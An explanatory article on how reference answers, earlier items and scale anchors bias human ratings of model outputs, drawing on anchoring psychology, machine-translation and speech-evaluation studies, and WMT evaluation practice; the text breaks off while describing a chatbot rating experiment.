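# How reference answers, first-seen items and scale starting points shift human ratings of model outputs

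## What anchoring is and how people rate model outputs

Anchoring is the tendency of people's judgements to move towards a value or example they encountered earlier, called the anchor. Psychologists have studied it since the 1970s, mostly by asking people to estimate quantities they do not know, such as the length of a river. It matters for artificial intelligence because developers rely on people to score model outputs, and those scores can shift with things unrelated to the output, such as a reference answer on the same screen or the items the person scored earlier.

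Suppose a user asks a chatbot why bread goes stale, and the chatbot gives a correct but clumsy answer. A rater who sees only the question and the answer gives it 60 out of 100. A second rater, equally careful and with the same taste, sees the same answer below a well-written one labelled with a score of 100, and gives it 74. A gap of this size is realistic. In *Studying the Effects of Cognitive Biases in Evaluation of Conversational Agents* (Santhanam, Karduni and Shaikh, 2020), crowdworkers scored chatbot replies with or without a reference worth 100, and one pair of groups averaged 72.94 and 58.92.

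### How people rate model outputs

The simplest format is the absolute rating, in which a rater scores one output on a scale, such as readability from 1 to 5 or overall quality from 0 to 100. Each rater has to decide what a 3 or a 60 means. Some avoid the ends of a five-point scale and others use them freely, so two raters with the same opinion of an answer may give it different scores.

To give raters a common standard, some studies show them a reference answer to rate outputs against. Sometimes the reference has no number, and raters only judge how well the output measures up to it. In other studies it has a fixed value, often 100, and raters may write any number, so an output judged twice as readable as the reference would get 200. Psychologists call this second method magnitude estimation. The reference is also an obvious candidate for an anchor.

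In a pairwise comparison, the rater sees two outputs for the same prompt and chooses the better one, sometimes adding whether it is slightly or much better. The rater gives no score, so there is no number to anchor on, but the rater does read each output in the context of the other.

Developers use human ratings mainly to compare systems and to train reward models. To compare systems, they average the scores or count how often one system's outputs beat another's. A reward model predicts how a person would rate a response to a given prompt, and developers use it to train another model to produce responses that it scores highly. An anchor that adds ten points to every system's score doesn't change their ranking, but a reward model trained on scores from several different set-ups may learn the effect of the set-up as though it were quality.

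### Anchoring, contrast, fatigue and learning

The classic definition of anchoring comes from Tversky and Kahneman's *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974). They wrote that people often make an estimate by starting from an initial value and adjusting it, and that the adjustment is typically too small. Different starting values therefore lead to different estimates, each biased towards its own starting value. Later psychologists have mostly accepted this bias but argued about whether it happens because people adjust too little.

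In their best-known demonstration of anchoring, Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of their subjects to produce a number between 0 and 100. The subjects said whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was higher or lower than that number, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25 in the group given 10 and 45 in the group given 65. Paying subjects for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

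People can produce their own anchors. Tversky and Kahneman also gave high-school students five seconds to estimate a product. The median estimate was 2,250 among students who saw 8 × 7 × 6 and so on down to 1, and 512 among those who saw the same numbers in ascending order. The right answer is 40,320. Presumably each group multiplied the first few numbers and extrapolated. A rater who forms an impression from the first lines of a long answer may be doing something similar, though the experiment did not test this.

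A shift in judgement towards an earlier item is called assimilation, and a shift away from it is called contrast. Both are context effects because they depend on what the earlier item was. In *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2024) give everyday examples. A very tall person makes others seem shorter (contrast), while an unethical politician can make other politicians seem less ethical (assimilation). Similarly, a decent model output that follows a brilliant one may be rated lower through contrast or higher through assimilation. Anchoring in the usual sense means assimilation.

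Fatigue and learning also change ratings over a session and are easy to mistake for anchoring, but they depend on how many items a person has rated, not on what those items were. Tired raters settle for answers that seem good enough, while raters who are still learning the task may become more accurate. Beck and colleagues studied 908 people who labelled tweets for hate speech and offensive language in batches of 50. The fiftieth tweet in a batch was about 2.8 percentage points less likely than the first to be labelled hate speech, and 4.5 points less likely to be labelled offensive language. They suspect fatigue or boredom, but everyone who worked on a given batch saw its tweets in the same order, so they cannot separate fatigue from learning, or either of these from assimilation and contrast. Separating them would require showing the same item at the same position after different predecessors.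 A rating that changes with the predecessor shows a context effect, while one that changes only with the position is more likely due to fatigue or learning.

### Three explanations

The explanations below all predict that raters will tend to score an answer higher when they see a score of 100 next to it. They differ on what changes in the rater, and therefore on where else the effect should appear.

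#### Too little adjustment

On this account, the rater starts at the anchor and adjusts in steps, stopping at the first score that seems acceptable. *Extremeness Aversion Is a Cause of Anchoring* (2018) summarizes this theory and credits it to Epley and Gilovich. Suppose a rater would accept any score between 45 and 75 for the answer about bread. The rater would stop at 75 when adjusting down from 100 and at 45 when adjusting up from 0, and could give either score honestly. The anchor's pull should therefore be larger when raters are less sure, because the acceptable range is wider, and smaller when something makes them keep adjusting.

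The theory has trouble explaining the effect of anchors that are already acceptable. *Explaining the Enigmatic Anchoring Effect* (Strack and Mussweiler, 1997) cites an experiment by Northcraft and Neale in which people estimated the value of a house listed at $74,900. Anchors from $65,900 to $83,900 all shifted their estimates, although every one was a believable price. Someone who starts inside the acceptable range has no boundary at which to stop adjusting. This is the common case for ratings, because few designers would pick an obviously absurd reference score.

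#### Matching evidence

Strack and Mussweiler instead proposed selective accessibility, the idea that an anchor changes what the judge has in mind. To decide whether an answer is as good as the reference, a rater first tests the idea that it is, and so looks for features that fit, such as accuracy, politeness or coverage of the main cause. Those features are still fresh in the rater's mind when they pick a score.

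They tested it in three studies. In the first, 32 students answered questions about either the Brandenburg Gate or Cologne Cathedral. Some judged whether the gate was taller or shorter than either 150 metres (the high anchor) or 25 metres (the low anchor), then estimated its height or width. When both questions concerned the same dimension, the high-anchor group's estimates averaged 1.20 standard deviations above the overall mean for the question, and the low-anchor group's averaged 0.55 below it. When the dimension changed, the averages were 0.20 and 0.44 below the mean, so the gap nearly vanished. If the number alone had caused the effect, switching from height to width should have made no difference.

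The second study, with another 32 students, also found contrast, where estimates move away from the anchor. Students compared, for instance, the average winter temperature of the Antarctic with −20°C or −50°C, and then estimated the temperature of either the Antarctic or Hawaii. Estimates for the Antarctic moved towards the anchor, while those for Hawaii moved away from it. Thinking about a milder Antarctic led people to give a colder estimate for Hawaii. Each condition had only eight people, and the effect was stronger for temperature than for a parallel question about philosophers' years of birth, so the reversal is suggestive and its size is unknown.

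The third study, with 67 people, measured response times. When the anchor was plausible, people took longer over the comparison but then made their estimates faster, as would be expected if the comparison had already brought useful facts to mind. They could dismiss an implausible anchor quickly, but doing so didn't help them make the estimate faster.

If selective accessibility is right, anchoring changes what the rater believes about the output. The shift should then also appear where no scale is involved, such as in the rater's written comments or a later choice between this output and another. It should be strongest on the quality that the rater compared, so a reference that leads raters to compare readability should shift readability scores more than accuracy scores. An earlier item of a very different kind might push ratings away from its own rating.

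#### A change in the use of the scale

Frederick and Mochon proposed in 2012 that an anchor changes what the numbers on a scale mean to people without changing their beliefs. After someone considers a small number, large numbers seem larger. A rater who has just considered a 10 therefore needs a lower number than usual to express the same opinion, and a rater who has just considered a 100 needs a higher one. Under this theory, the two raters of the bread answer have the same opinion and differ only in the numbers they use to express it. The anchor should affect only ratings on the scale where it appeared, so it should not change a later pairwise comparison.

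*Effects of Visual Priming on Rating Scale Usage* (Schoonees, Groenen and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment in which an earlier rating task, rather than a single number, shifted scale use in this way. About half of 1,621 survey respondents were randomly assigned to judge how full of red some pictured cylinders were, first on a five-point scale and then in percentages. All respondents then answered 16 five-point questions about their attitudes to innovation and possessions. Those who had seen the cylinders chose the lowest category 19.6% of the time, against 27.5% for the rest, and chose categories 3 and 4 more often. The cylinders gave respondents no information about their own attitudes, so the natural explanation is that they used the scale differently, although Schoonees and colleagues also suggest that the task made people pay more attention. The effect was strongest over the first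 ten to fifteen questions.

The theory fits less well with the results of a direct test of numerical anchors. *Anchoring without scale distortion* (2021) reports an experiment that placed twelve other questions involving different values on the same scale between the anchor and the estimate. If numbers distort the scale, the most recent ones should distort it most. But the original anchors still had a clear effect, and the number just before the estimate had little.

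These explanations can be true together. *Both Insufficient Adjustment and Selective Accessibility Exist in the Anchoring* argues that the two in its title both occur, and cites earlier work suggesting that people rely more on adjustment when they come up with the anchor themselves. *Extremeness Aversion Is a Cause of Anchoring* adds reluctance to give extreme answers as another cause. For someone collecting ratings, it matters whether an anchor changes the rater's opinion or only the number they report. A statistical correction or a switch to pairwise comparison could in principle recover the opinion if only the number changes. If the opinion itself changes, there is no unanchored opinion left to recover, so it is better to keep the anchor away from the rater.

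### A linear model of the pull

A simple formula describes the size of an anchoring effect without taking sides on its cause:

r = (1 − w)v + wa

Here v is the rating a person would give with no anchor, a is the anchor, and r is the rating the person actually gives. The pull weight w is the fraction of the distance from v to a that the rating moves, so r equals v when w = 0 and a when w = 1. For the answer about bread, v = 60 and a = 100. With w = 0.35, the rating is 0.65 × 60 + 0.35 × 100 = 39 + 35 = 74.

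Measuring w directly requires an unanchored group, since w = (r − v)/(a − v). If there are only two anchored groups and w is the same for both, the v terms cancel, and w is the difference between the ratings divided by the difference between the anchors. In the wheel of fortune experiment, w is (45 − 25)/(65 − 10), or about 0.36. For the length of the Mississippi, *Robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments* quotes median estimates of 300 and 1,500 miles after anchors of 70 and 2,000 miles, from an experiment by Jacowitz and Kahneman, which gives a w of about 0.62.

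Under this formula, a shared reference narrows the gap between two systems' scores. Suppose that the systems deserve 60 and 40, and that raters see both alongside a reference worth 100. With w = 0.35, the scores become 74 and 61, so the order is preserved but the gap shrinks from 20 points to 13. If the random variation in ratings lies in v, it shrinks in proportion and the systems are as easy to tell apart as before. If it enters later, when raters turn an opinion into a number, it takes about 2.4 times as many ratings to detect the difference as reliably.

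Mixing set-ups is more dangerous because it can reverse a ranking. A system that deserves 50 scores 67.5 when rated next to the reference, so it appears to beat a system that deserves 60 and was rated on its own. An anchor can also make raters look more reliable than they are, because it pulls their scores closer together. By the same formula, two raters who would have given 50 and 70 give 67.5 and 80.5 instead.

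The model cannot produce contrast, where a rating moves away from the anchor, because r must fall between v and a whenever w lies between 0 and 1. If a rater has just seen an answer worth 95 and marks a 60-point answer down to 52, the formula gives w = −0.23, which cannot be a share of the distance from v to a. No single w can describe Strack and Mussweiler's second study either, because one estimate moved toward the anchor and another moved away from the same anchor.

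A constant w also fails for distant anchors. One of the implausible anchors in Strack and Mussweiler's third study was a whale 900 metres long. For a person who would otherwise say 30 metres, w = 0.35 predicts an estimate of about 335 metres. The effect they found was much smaller. Their implausible anchors mostly lay more than ten standard deviations from people's usual answers, against about one for the plausible anchors, yet the difference between high-anchor and low-anchor estimates rose only from 0.17 to 0.42 standard deviations. On a scale that stops at 100, an anchor cannot be so far away, so a constant w is a more reasonable approximation. Coarse scales cause a smaller problem, because a pull from 3 to 3.4 on a five-point scale will leave some raters at 3 and move others a whole point.

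### How well the effect replicates

The evidence is very strong for the classic anchoring procedure, in which people consider a number and then estimate a quantity. Klein, Ratliff and colleagues (2014), in *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, ran the "Many Labs" project, which repeated tests of 13 psychological effects in 36 samples with 6,344 participants in total. Four of its questions tested anchoring, using numbers that were clearly too large or too small. They measured the effects in Cohen's d, the difference between two group averages in standard deviations, where 0.8 counts as large by convention. Cohen's d was 2.42 for the number of babies born per day in the United States, 2.23 for the height of Mount Everest, 1.79 for the population of Chicago, and 1.17 for the distance from San Francisco to New York. All four effects were statistically significant in every sample. The original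 experiment had a d of 0.93, but it used a different design and that figure is an average over 15 questions, so the comparison is only rough.

Incidental anchors, numbers that happen to be nearby and that nobody asks about, have replicated poorly. A much-cited earlier study found that people expect to pay more for a meal at a restaurant called Studio 97 than at one called Studio 17. Shanks and colleagues (2020), in *Do Incidental Environmental Anchors Bias Consumers' Price Estimations?*, used the same basic method in three studies and found no significant effect, while standard anchors worked well. FORRT's catalogue of replications, in its entry *Incidental environmental anchors*, also lists an attempt by Many Labs 2, a successor to the 2014 project. That attempt found an effect of d = 0.04, compared with 0.30 in the original study.

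*Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis, also casts doubt on some of the classic conditions. It finds reduced or null effects when anchors are random numbers, when they come from a different dimension, and when people have incentives to be accurate. These results are in tension with the wheel of fortune experiment, where the number was visibly random and payment for accuracy made no difference. *Anchoring in Economics* (Li, Maniadis and Sedikides, 2020) reviews 53 studies of the prices at which people say they would buy or sell. It reports strong, consistent effects in early studies and weaker, less consistent ones in later studies.

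Rating a model's output against a reference worth 100 resembles the classic anchoring procedure much more than the incidental one, because the rater has to consider the number and has reason to think it relevant. A stray figure elsewhere on the screen is probably harmless. But the large Many Labs effects come from questions about facts that most people don't know, whereas a rater has the whole answer in front of them. Klein and colleagues suspect that differences in knowledge explain some of the variation between their samples. If so, anchoring should be weaker for an answer about bread than for a legal or medical answer that the rater cannot check.

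An estimate of w is best read as an average over many raters in one set-up, rather than as a trait of any one rater. Röseler (2024) collected a large set of scores for individual susceptibility to anchoring and found that most of the tasks used to measure it have very low reliability. Where the reliability was acceptable, it was doubtful that the scores measured susceptibility at all. There is therefore little basis for screening out particular raters as easily anchored.

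## Deciding whether to show raters a reference answer

A reference answer can both inform a rater and bias them. A reference that explains why bread goes stale may teach the rater the facts, but it may also lead them to score outputs higher for resembling it and lower for differing from it. You can test for this reference bias by swapping in an equally good reference and seeing whether the output's score changes. Two correct explanations of staling contain the same facts, so a change in score would come from something other than the facts.

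Suppose the chatbot's answer is that bread goes stale because its starch forms crystals as the loaf cools. One reference answer uses nearly the same words, while another describes the same process as starch molecules lining up again after baking and stiffening the crumb. A rater who knows some food chemistry will give the same score with either reference, but one who doesn't may see the second and conclude that the chatbot missed the cause. The raters who most need a reference answer are therefore the most likely to be biased by its wording.

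Swapping the reference cannot detect a shift that every reference causes. If presenting any text as the correct answer makes raters mark everything else down by ten points, the scores will be ten points lower whichever text is used. Detecting this bias requires a group of raters who see the same text without the label "correct answer". The best evidence on swapping comes from machine translation, and on labels from synthetic speech. In both cases the references carry no score, unlike the reference worth 100 in the chatbot experiment described earlier.

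### The dispute over translation

In source-based rating, a bilingual rater compares a translation with the original text. In reference-based rating, a rater who needs to know only the target language compares it with a professional human translation. Reference-based rating is cheaper, but it assumes that raters will recognize a good translation that differs from the reference.

In *Reference Bias in Monolingual Machine Translation Evaluation*, Fomicheva and Specia (2016) tested this assumption with 100 machine translations of Chinese news sentences into English. Four teams of professional translators had each translated the same sentences, producing four references. Twenty volunteers, all translators or researchers in related fields, each rated all 100 outputs. They were split into four groups of five, and each group saw a different reference. They judged how much of the reference's meaning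 the output expressed, from 1 (none) to 5 (all). Five more raters who knew Chinese compared the outputs with the source instead.

If the choice of reference matters, two raters who see the same reference should agree more than two who see different ones. Fomicheva and Specia measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa averaged 0.197 for pairs who saw the same reference, 0.163 for pairs who saw different references and 0.190 for pairs who saw the source. The four groups of raters who each saw a different reference gave average scores of 1.98, 2.34, 2.56 and 2.74. Fomicheva and Specia concluded that the reference strongly biases raters, and recommended comparing outputs with the source.

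In one of their examples, the output "But all this is beyond the control of you" averaged 3.4 in the group whose reference read "But all this is beyond your control", and 2.0, 2.0 and 2.8 in the other groups. But the references are not equally good. One of the groups that gave it 2.0 saw "However, not everything is up to you to decide", which claims less than the Chinese original. Those raters had to judge how much of the reference's meaning the output expressed, so a low score may have been correct.

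Fomicheva and Specia used a program to measure how similar each output was to each of its four references, then picked the 100 sentences whose scores varied most across the references. This makes an effect easier to find, so the effect on ordinary sentences is probably smaller.

#### The reanalysis

Ma, Graham and colleagues (2017), in *Further Investigation into Reference Bias in Monolingual Evaluation of Machine Translation*, went through the data and the released code, and found that the confidence intervals around the kappas were too narrow. The original analysis estimated them by repeatedly drawing pairs of raters and recomputing the average, a method similar to the bootstrap. Ma and colleagues identified these errors:

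- The intervals covered a much smaller share of the recomputed averages than the stated 99%.
- The code drew only 50 samples, where 1,000 would be typical.
- It drew each sample without replacement, so no pair could appear twice in it.
- It used 20 pairs per sample, although there were 40 pairs with the same reference and 150 with different ones.

Correcting the first error alone made the intervals overlap, even at the 95% level. Ma and colleagues then compared individual pairs of raters. The kappas differed significantly in 13% of comparisons between a same-reference pair and a different-reference pair, and in 12% of comparisons between two pairs from the same category, so the reference seemed to make almost no difference to agreement.

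They also rejected the evidence from the average scores. The four group averages span 0.76 points, but individual raters' averages span up to 0.97 points within a single group, where everyone used the same reference. They argued that ordinary differences in strictness could therefore explain the gaps between groups.

This last argument is weaker than it looks, because the 0.97 is a distance between individuals, while the 0.76 is a distance between averages of five people, which should vary much less. The within-group spans (0.97, 0.91, 0.66 and 0.55) imply a standard deviation of about 0.33 between raters. An average of five such raters has a standard error of 0.33/√5, or about 0.15, so four such averages would typically span about 0.3, and the actual span is two and a half times that. If the raters were assigned at random, chance would produce a span that large only once or twice in a hundred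 experiments. Fomicheva and Specia say only that they divided the raters into groups, so an unlucky or uneven division is still possible.

Even if the references did cause these gaps, the group averages don't support the explanation that raters favour outputs worded like the reference. Fomicheva and Specia also scored the outputs with BLEU, which counts the word sequences an output shares with a reference. The outputs overlapped least with the fourth reference (0.106, against 0.137 to 0.168 for the others), yet the group that saw it gave the highest scores. Perhaps that reference was simpler and its meaning was easier to match.

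#### A test with post-edited outputs

Ma and colleagues then ran their own test, in which professional translators corrected each machine output using the source, without seeing any reference. The corrected version, called a post-edit, should differ from the output only where the output is wrong. A rater who compares the two therefore has no reason to penalize the output for a legitimate difference in wording. If ordinary references cause bias, some outputs should score well against their post-edits and badly against the reference.

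Crowdworkers rated 100 Chinese–English outputs and 70 English–Spanish ones from 0 to 100. One set of ratings used an ordinary reference, and the other used the post-edit. Each output's score was the average of at least 15 ratings. The two sets of scores correlated at r = 0.885 for Chinese–English and 0.854 for English–Spanish. BLEU, which depends on resemblance to the reference, correlated with the post-edit scores at only 0.399 and 0.588. Ma and colleagues found no significant evidence of reference bias.

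Each language pair had one clear outlier, an output that scored high against the post-edit and low against the reference. In the Chinese–English case, the reference contained a mistake. In the English–Spanish case, the source was "A straightforward man". The output had *sencillo* (simple) for "straightforward" and the reference had *sincero* (sincere). Ma and colleagues accepted both as correct, and reasonably said that one such case does not establish a general problem. It is still an example of reference bias, because a correct output lost points for using a different sense of the word than an equally correct reference.

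The test is good evidence that raters do not behave like BLEU, but it can miss several things, most importantly a uniform shift in scores. Ma and colleagues standardized the scores before comparing them, and even without that step, the correlation would have been the same if the ordinary reference had lowered every score by ten points.

An overall correlation can also miss a small advantage for particular systems. A correlation of 0.885 leaves about 22% of the variation in one set of scores unexplained by the other, and 0.854 leaves about 27%. Some of that is surely noise, but some could come from a system gaining a few points because its style resembles the reference. A post-edit is also itself a reference, and it is unusually similar to the output. If similarity makes raters generous, the post-edit scores are too high as well, so they don't measure how people would rate the output without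 a reference.

*On The Evaluation of Machine Translation Systems Trained With Back-Translation* (2019) reports a comparison of the two rating methods at the level of whole systems. Professional translators rated a set of English–German systems using both methods, and the source-based and reference-based scores correlated at 0.90. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.55 to 0.98, so the agreement could be anywhere from fairly loose to nearly perfect.

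The wording of a sound reference probably matters little for ranking systems, as long as raters see the same reference for every system. It is less certain to leave the scores themselves unchanged, which is another reason not to mix scores from different set-ups.

Later papers do not always describe this dispute accurately. *REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) says that Ma and colleagues extended the original finding of bias, but they disputed it.

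#### When the reference is wrong

The work by Kim and colleagues is more useful on the related question of whether references deserve to be the standard. The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) runs a large annual comparison of translation systems, and in some of its evaluations experts mark errors in the human reference as well as in the machine outputs. Kim and colleagues collected the 2022 to 2024 results. Experts marked at least one error in 19% to 87% of reference segments, depending on the language pair. The reference ranked first in five of six language pairs in 2022 and 2023, and in none of the three in 2024.

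Many of those errors are minor, but a rater who works only from the reference cannot spot the serious ones and will mark down a correct output that disagrees with a wrong reference. This problem grows as models improve, because a disagreement is then less likely to be the model's mistake.

### Removing the label in speech tests

Speech researchers often use a listening test called MUSHRA. On each page, listeners hear several versions of the same sentence and rate them from 0 to 100. The page also has a human recording labelled as the reference, an unlabelled copy of that recording mixed in with the other samples, and a deliberately degraded version. (Audio engineers call the degraded version an anchor, in a narrower sense than the one used here.)

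Engineers designed the test for audio compression, where the reference is the upper limit because a compressed file can at best sound identical to the original. But a speech synthesis system may read a sentence with a different rhythm from the human speaker and sound just as good or better.

In *Rethinking MUSHRA*, Varadhan, Gulati and colleagues (2024) studied how a labelled reference affects ratings of modern speech systems. They collected 246,000 ratings from 492 listeners in Hindi and Tamil, covering three systems and 100 sentences per language. Some listeners took the standard test. Others took a version without the labelled reference, where the human recording appeared only among the unlabelled samples. Smaller groups filled in a detailed scoresheet, with or without the label. A later English experiment compared the standard test with a version that used the scoresheet without the label.

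| Language | Version | Human recording | Best system | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tamil | Labelled | 85.22 | 71.38 | 13.84 |
| Tamil | Unlabelled | 78.69 | 76.64 | 2.05 |
| Tamil | Labelled, scoresheet | 94.61 | 88.82 | 5.79 |
| Tamil | Unlabelled, scoresheet | 95.99 | 91.10 | 4.89 |
| Hindi | Labelled | 84.18 | 67.65 | 16.53 |
| Hindi | Unlabelled | 76.39 | 68.75 | 7.64 |
| Hindi | Labelled, scoresheet | 90.87 | 75.62 | 15.25 |
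| Hindi | Unlabelled, scoresheet | 88.63 | 85.68 | 2.95 |
| English | Labelled | 82.62 | 73.27 | 9.35 |
| English | Unlabelled, scoresheet | 79.57 | 78.47 | 1.10 |

To find out how large the gap should be, they also had 15 listeners per language compare the human recording with a system's version, without knowing which was which, and give a preference between −3 and +3. In Tamil, the best system came out slightly ahead of the human, at +0.24, and listeners preferred it in 54% of comparisons, against 41% for the human. The best English system was also ahead, at +0.21, while the best Hindi system was slightly behind, at −0.10.

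The Tamil results are the clearest evidence that a label can distort ratings. Listeners in the standard test rated the human recording almost 14 points higher than a system that other listeners preferred in a blind comparison. Without the label, the human recording's score fell by 6.5 points and the system's rose by 5.3, which nearly closed the gap.

In Hindi the gap fell from 16.5 points to 7.6, almost entirely because the human recording lost 7.8 points. The best system gained only 1.1. The label seems to have inflated the human recording's score more than it lowered the systems' scores, probably because listeners can recognize the unlabelled copy as identical to the labelled recording and give it a high mark without judging its quality. If so, a developer would learn much the same about how good the Hindi systems are from either version, but the labelled one would badly mislead them about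 how far the systems are from human speech.

#### How far to trust the comparison

Different listeners took each version of the test. In Hindi, 113 took the labelled version and 102 the unlabelled one; in Tamil, 100 and 97 did. Varadhan and colleagues recruited the listeners through agencies and trained them, but do not report assigning them to versions at random, so one group may simply have been stricter.

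A difference in strictness alone does not fit the results, though, because it should have moved all the scores in the same direction. In Tamil, the human recording fell by 6.5 points while every other sample rose by 1.8 to 5.3. In Hindi, it fell by 7.8 while the other samples moved by about two points or less. If the label had no effect, this pattern would require a group of raters who were harsh specifically towards the human recording.

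Another Hindi result is harder to reconcile with the label as the explanation. Varadhan and colleagues ran an extended Hindi test, which they describe as the original test with two more samples per page, so the labelled reference should still have been there. Yet the human recording averaged 76.39, the same to two decimal places as in the unlabelled test, and the gap between it and the system that had come first in the original test was 7.4 points. Either the extended test had no label, the human recording can lose its lead for some other reason, or one of the figures is wrong. They do not comment on the match. The Tamil evidence does not depend on this result, so it is the safer basis for a conclusion.

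Varadhan and colleagues also point to the degraded Hindi sample, a muffled copy of the human recording, which scored 70.81 in the standard test, above all three systems. They suggest that listeners rewarded it for matching the labelled reference. But it scored 71.83 in the unlabelled test, so listeners apparently preferred a muffled human voice to the synthetic ones even without a labelled reference to match it to.

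In a survey of 89 listeners after the test, 55% said they preferred one of two samples because it was closer to the reference. This shows that listeners compared samples with the reference, but not that they were making a mistake. Their instructions were to listen to the reference first to understand what high quality sounds like.

A standard rule for discarding unreliable listeners may make the effect worse, because it removes people who disagree with the assumption that the reference is the best sample. MUSHRA guidelines exclude anyone who rates the hidden copy of the reference below 90 on more than 15% of items. When Varadhan and colleagues applied stricter versions of this rule to their Hindi data, the reference's score rose and the systems' scores fell, although the ranking stayed the same.

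### Choosing what raters see

The decision depends mainly on whether raters can tell a correct output from an incorrect one without help. A labelled reference adds little information and some risk if they can, but their ratings may be meaningless without one if they can't.

#### The source alone

For translation, the alternative to a reference is the source text. *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (2018) describes an evaluation that used the source to avoid reference bias, and so needed bilingual raters. *Source-Free MT Evaluation Is Not MT Evaluation* (2026) argues that accuracy in translation means faithfulness to the source, and that a reference is only one possible rendering of it. A reference can then serve as supporting evidence, but not as the standard.

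Rating against the source doesn't necessarily make raters less consistent. In Fomicheva and Specia's experiment, basic kappa was 0.190 for pairs who used the source and 0.197 for pairs who shared a reference. The gap was wider on a version of kappa that gives partial credit for near misses (0.336 and 0.373). Part of any advantage from sharing a reference may be artificial, because the reference anchors both raters' scores.

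Many chatbot tasks include something that serves as the source. A rater can check a summary against the article, or an answer about a contract against the contract. The question about bread doesn't contain the facts needed to judge the answer, so the choice is between using raters who already know the subject, giving raters time to look it up, and showing them a reference.

#### A labelled reference

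Ma and colleagues give practical reasons for showing a reference. Many more people can do the work, since raters need only one language. Rating against the source is slower and harder, and it adds inconsistency because raters' knowledge of the source language varies. They also expect that crowdworkers who see both the source and the reference will ignore the source or use it only occasionally. If they are right, showing both and telling raters to treat the reference as supporting evidence may not work well with crowdworkers.

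The same reasoning applies to a medical answer rated by people without medical training. Without a reference, they can judge only whether the answer is clear and sounds plausible, so they would rate a fluent wrong answer highly. Catching that error with a reference matters more than avoiding a bias of a few points towards the reference's wording.

Evaluators can avoid some of the risk by having an expert check the references first, since a wrong reference does more harm than an unusual one, and by showing raters the same reference for every system's output on a given prompt. For factual questions, it may also help to replace the reference answer with a short list of the facts a correct answer needs. The list keeps the information but removes most of the wording that an output could resemble, though neither the translation studies nor the speech study tested this approach.

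#### Several references

Showing raters two or three good answers makes it clear that more than one answer can be right, but raters then have more to read and someone has to write the extra references. Fomicheva and Specia had four references per sentence but showed each rater only one, so we can't tell from their experiment whether seeing several would have reduced the differences.

A cheaper option is to show each rater one reference, chosen at random from several. Suppose the choice of reference typically moves an output's score by 6 points in either direction. Averaging over four independent references reduces this to about 6/√4, or 3 points. Inter-rater agreement will probably fall, because raters no longer share the same bias, but the average will be closer to what a fair set of references would give. Comparing the scores for each reference afterwards also serves as the swap test. Averaging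 doesn't remove a shift that all the references share.

#### An unlabelled reference

If raters can judge quality unaided, the human answer can be mixed in unlabelled with the model outputs. The ratings then show how the models compare with a person, which would not be a fair comparison if the answer were labelled. *Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation* (2020) describes this problem in the German–English part of WMT's 2019 evaluation. Raters there used the human reference as the standard, so it could not be rated alongside the systems, and the organizers needed a second human translation for the comparison.

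Even without a label, a very good reference answer can affect how raters see the other answers on the same screen. But they no longer have a reason to treat every difference from the reference as a fault.

#### A detailed scoresheet

With a scoresheet, raters know what to look for without seeing an ideal answer. In the speech study, Varadhan and colleagues had listeners count specific errors and rate liveliness, voice quality and rhythm from 0 to 100. A formula averaged these three ratings and subtracted penalties, such as 25 points for each skipped word and 10 for each serious mispronunciation. Listeners could revise their entries if the total seemed wrong, but did so in only 1.3% of cases.

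Standard deviations of the scores were 43% lower than in the standard test for Hindi and 53% lower for Tamil. Some of this reduction comes from the formula, which leaves less room for personal interpretation, so the reduction doesn't show that the scores are more accurate. The test also took nearly twice as long, and only 20 listeners per language used each version.

The scoresheet alone did not remove the effect of the label. When raters used the scoresheet with the label in place, the Hindi gap was 15.25 points, nearly as large as in the standard test. Removing the label as well reduced it to 2.95. In Tamil, the scoresheet narrowed the gap to 5.79 even with the label, but the gap was smallest, at 2.05, with neither the label nor the scoresheet. A scoresheet is mainly worth using to find out what is wrong with an output.

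### What the WMT evaluations do

WMT used reference-based rating for years, but dropped it in 2023 and now has people rate against the source. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) describe the 2025 procedure in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*. For most language pairs, raters marked each error in a translation as minor or major while looking at the source, then scored the passage from 0 to 100. Most were professional translators or linguists, and some were vetted bilingual crowdworkers. For two language pairs, raters classified the errors in more detail and a formula produced the score.

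Raters scored unlabelled human translations alongside the machine translations. The human translations were statistically tied for first place in 6 of 15 language pairs. In the other nine, at least one machine system did significantly better. This result would have been almost impossible to detect if raters had used the human translations as the standard.

Human references became even less important in 2026. WMT (2026) announced that many language pairs would have no human reference, and encouraged translators to produce the remaining ones by correcting machine output. Kanojia, Lo and colleagues (2026), in *In the Blind*, list ten pairs with no human reference. They built substitutes from machine translations, but only for automatic scoring programs, since the human raters did not need them.

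Those raters used a new method, which Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues had already tested on English–Japanese translations (*Contrastive ESA*, 2026). A rater sees the source next to several translations, marks the errors in each, and scores each from 0 to 100. One of the translations may be by a human, but it isn't labeled. An error in one translation is easier to notice when another gets the same phrase right, so the rater gets some of the benefit of a reference without being told that any version is the correct answer.

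When raters saw three translations on the screen instead of one, the time per passage fell from 77.8 to 53.7 seconds, and the average difference between two raters' scores for the same translation fell from 20.0 to 17.0 points. A translation scored about half a point lower on average when it appeared with stronger ones. Zouhar and colleagues consider this effect negligible, and it should largely cancel out between systems because they chose the other translations at random.

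The 2026 results also complicate the claim that human translations are no longer the best. Kanojia and colleagues recalculated the scores from the released ratings and found that translations written from scratch by humans came first overall. Machine translations corrected by humans came second or eighth, depending on whether they averaged over documents or over passages. The overall ranking is approximate, because these human versions existed for only six of the 16 language pairs they studied and raters did not score every system on the same texts. The difference between the two kinds of human translation still matters for anyone preparing references, because correcting a model's output is a cheap way to produce a reference but the result may be worse than some of the outputs raters compare with it.

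## Giving raters a scored example or a suggested answer

Some evaluators give the reference answer a score, usually 100. Others show raters a proposed score or label, often from a language model, for the output they are judging and ask them to correct it. Both practices tend to make raters agree more, which is easy to mistake for better ratings.

### A reference worth 100

The most direct test is the chatbot experiment by Santhanam and colleagues. They trained three chatbots on Reddit conversations and had 77 crowdworkers each rate 50 sets of replies. Each set contained a short conversation and one reply from each chatbot. Workers rated each reply's readability and its coherence (how well it fitted the conversation), using any number they liked. Forty-one of the workers also saw a standard reply with a score of 100 for both qualities. Some workers rated both qualities on one screen, and others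 rated them on separate screens.

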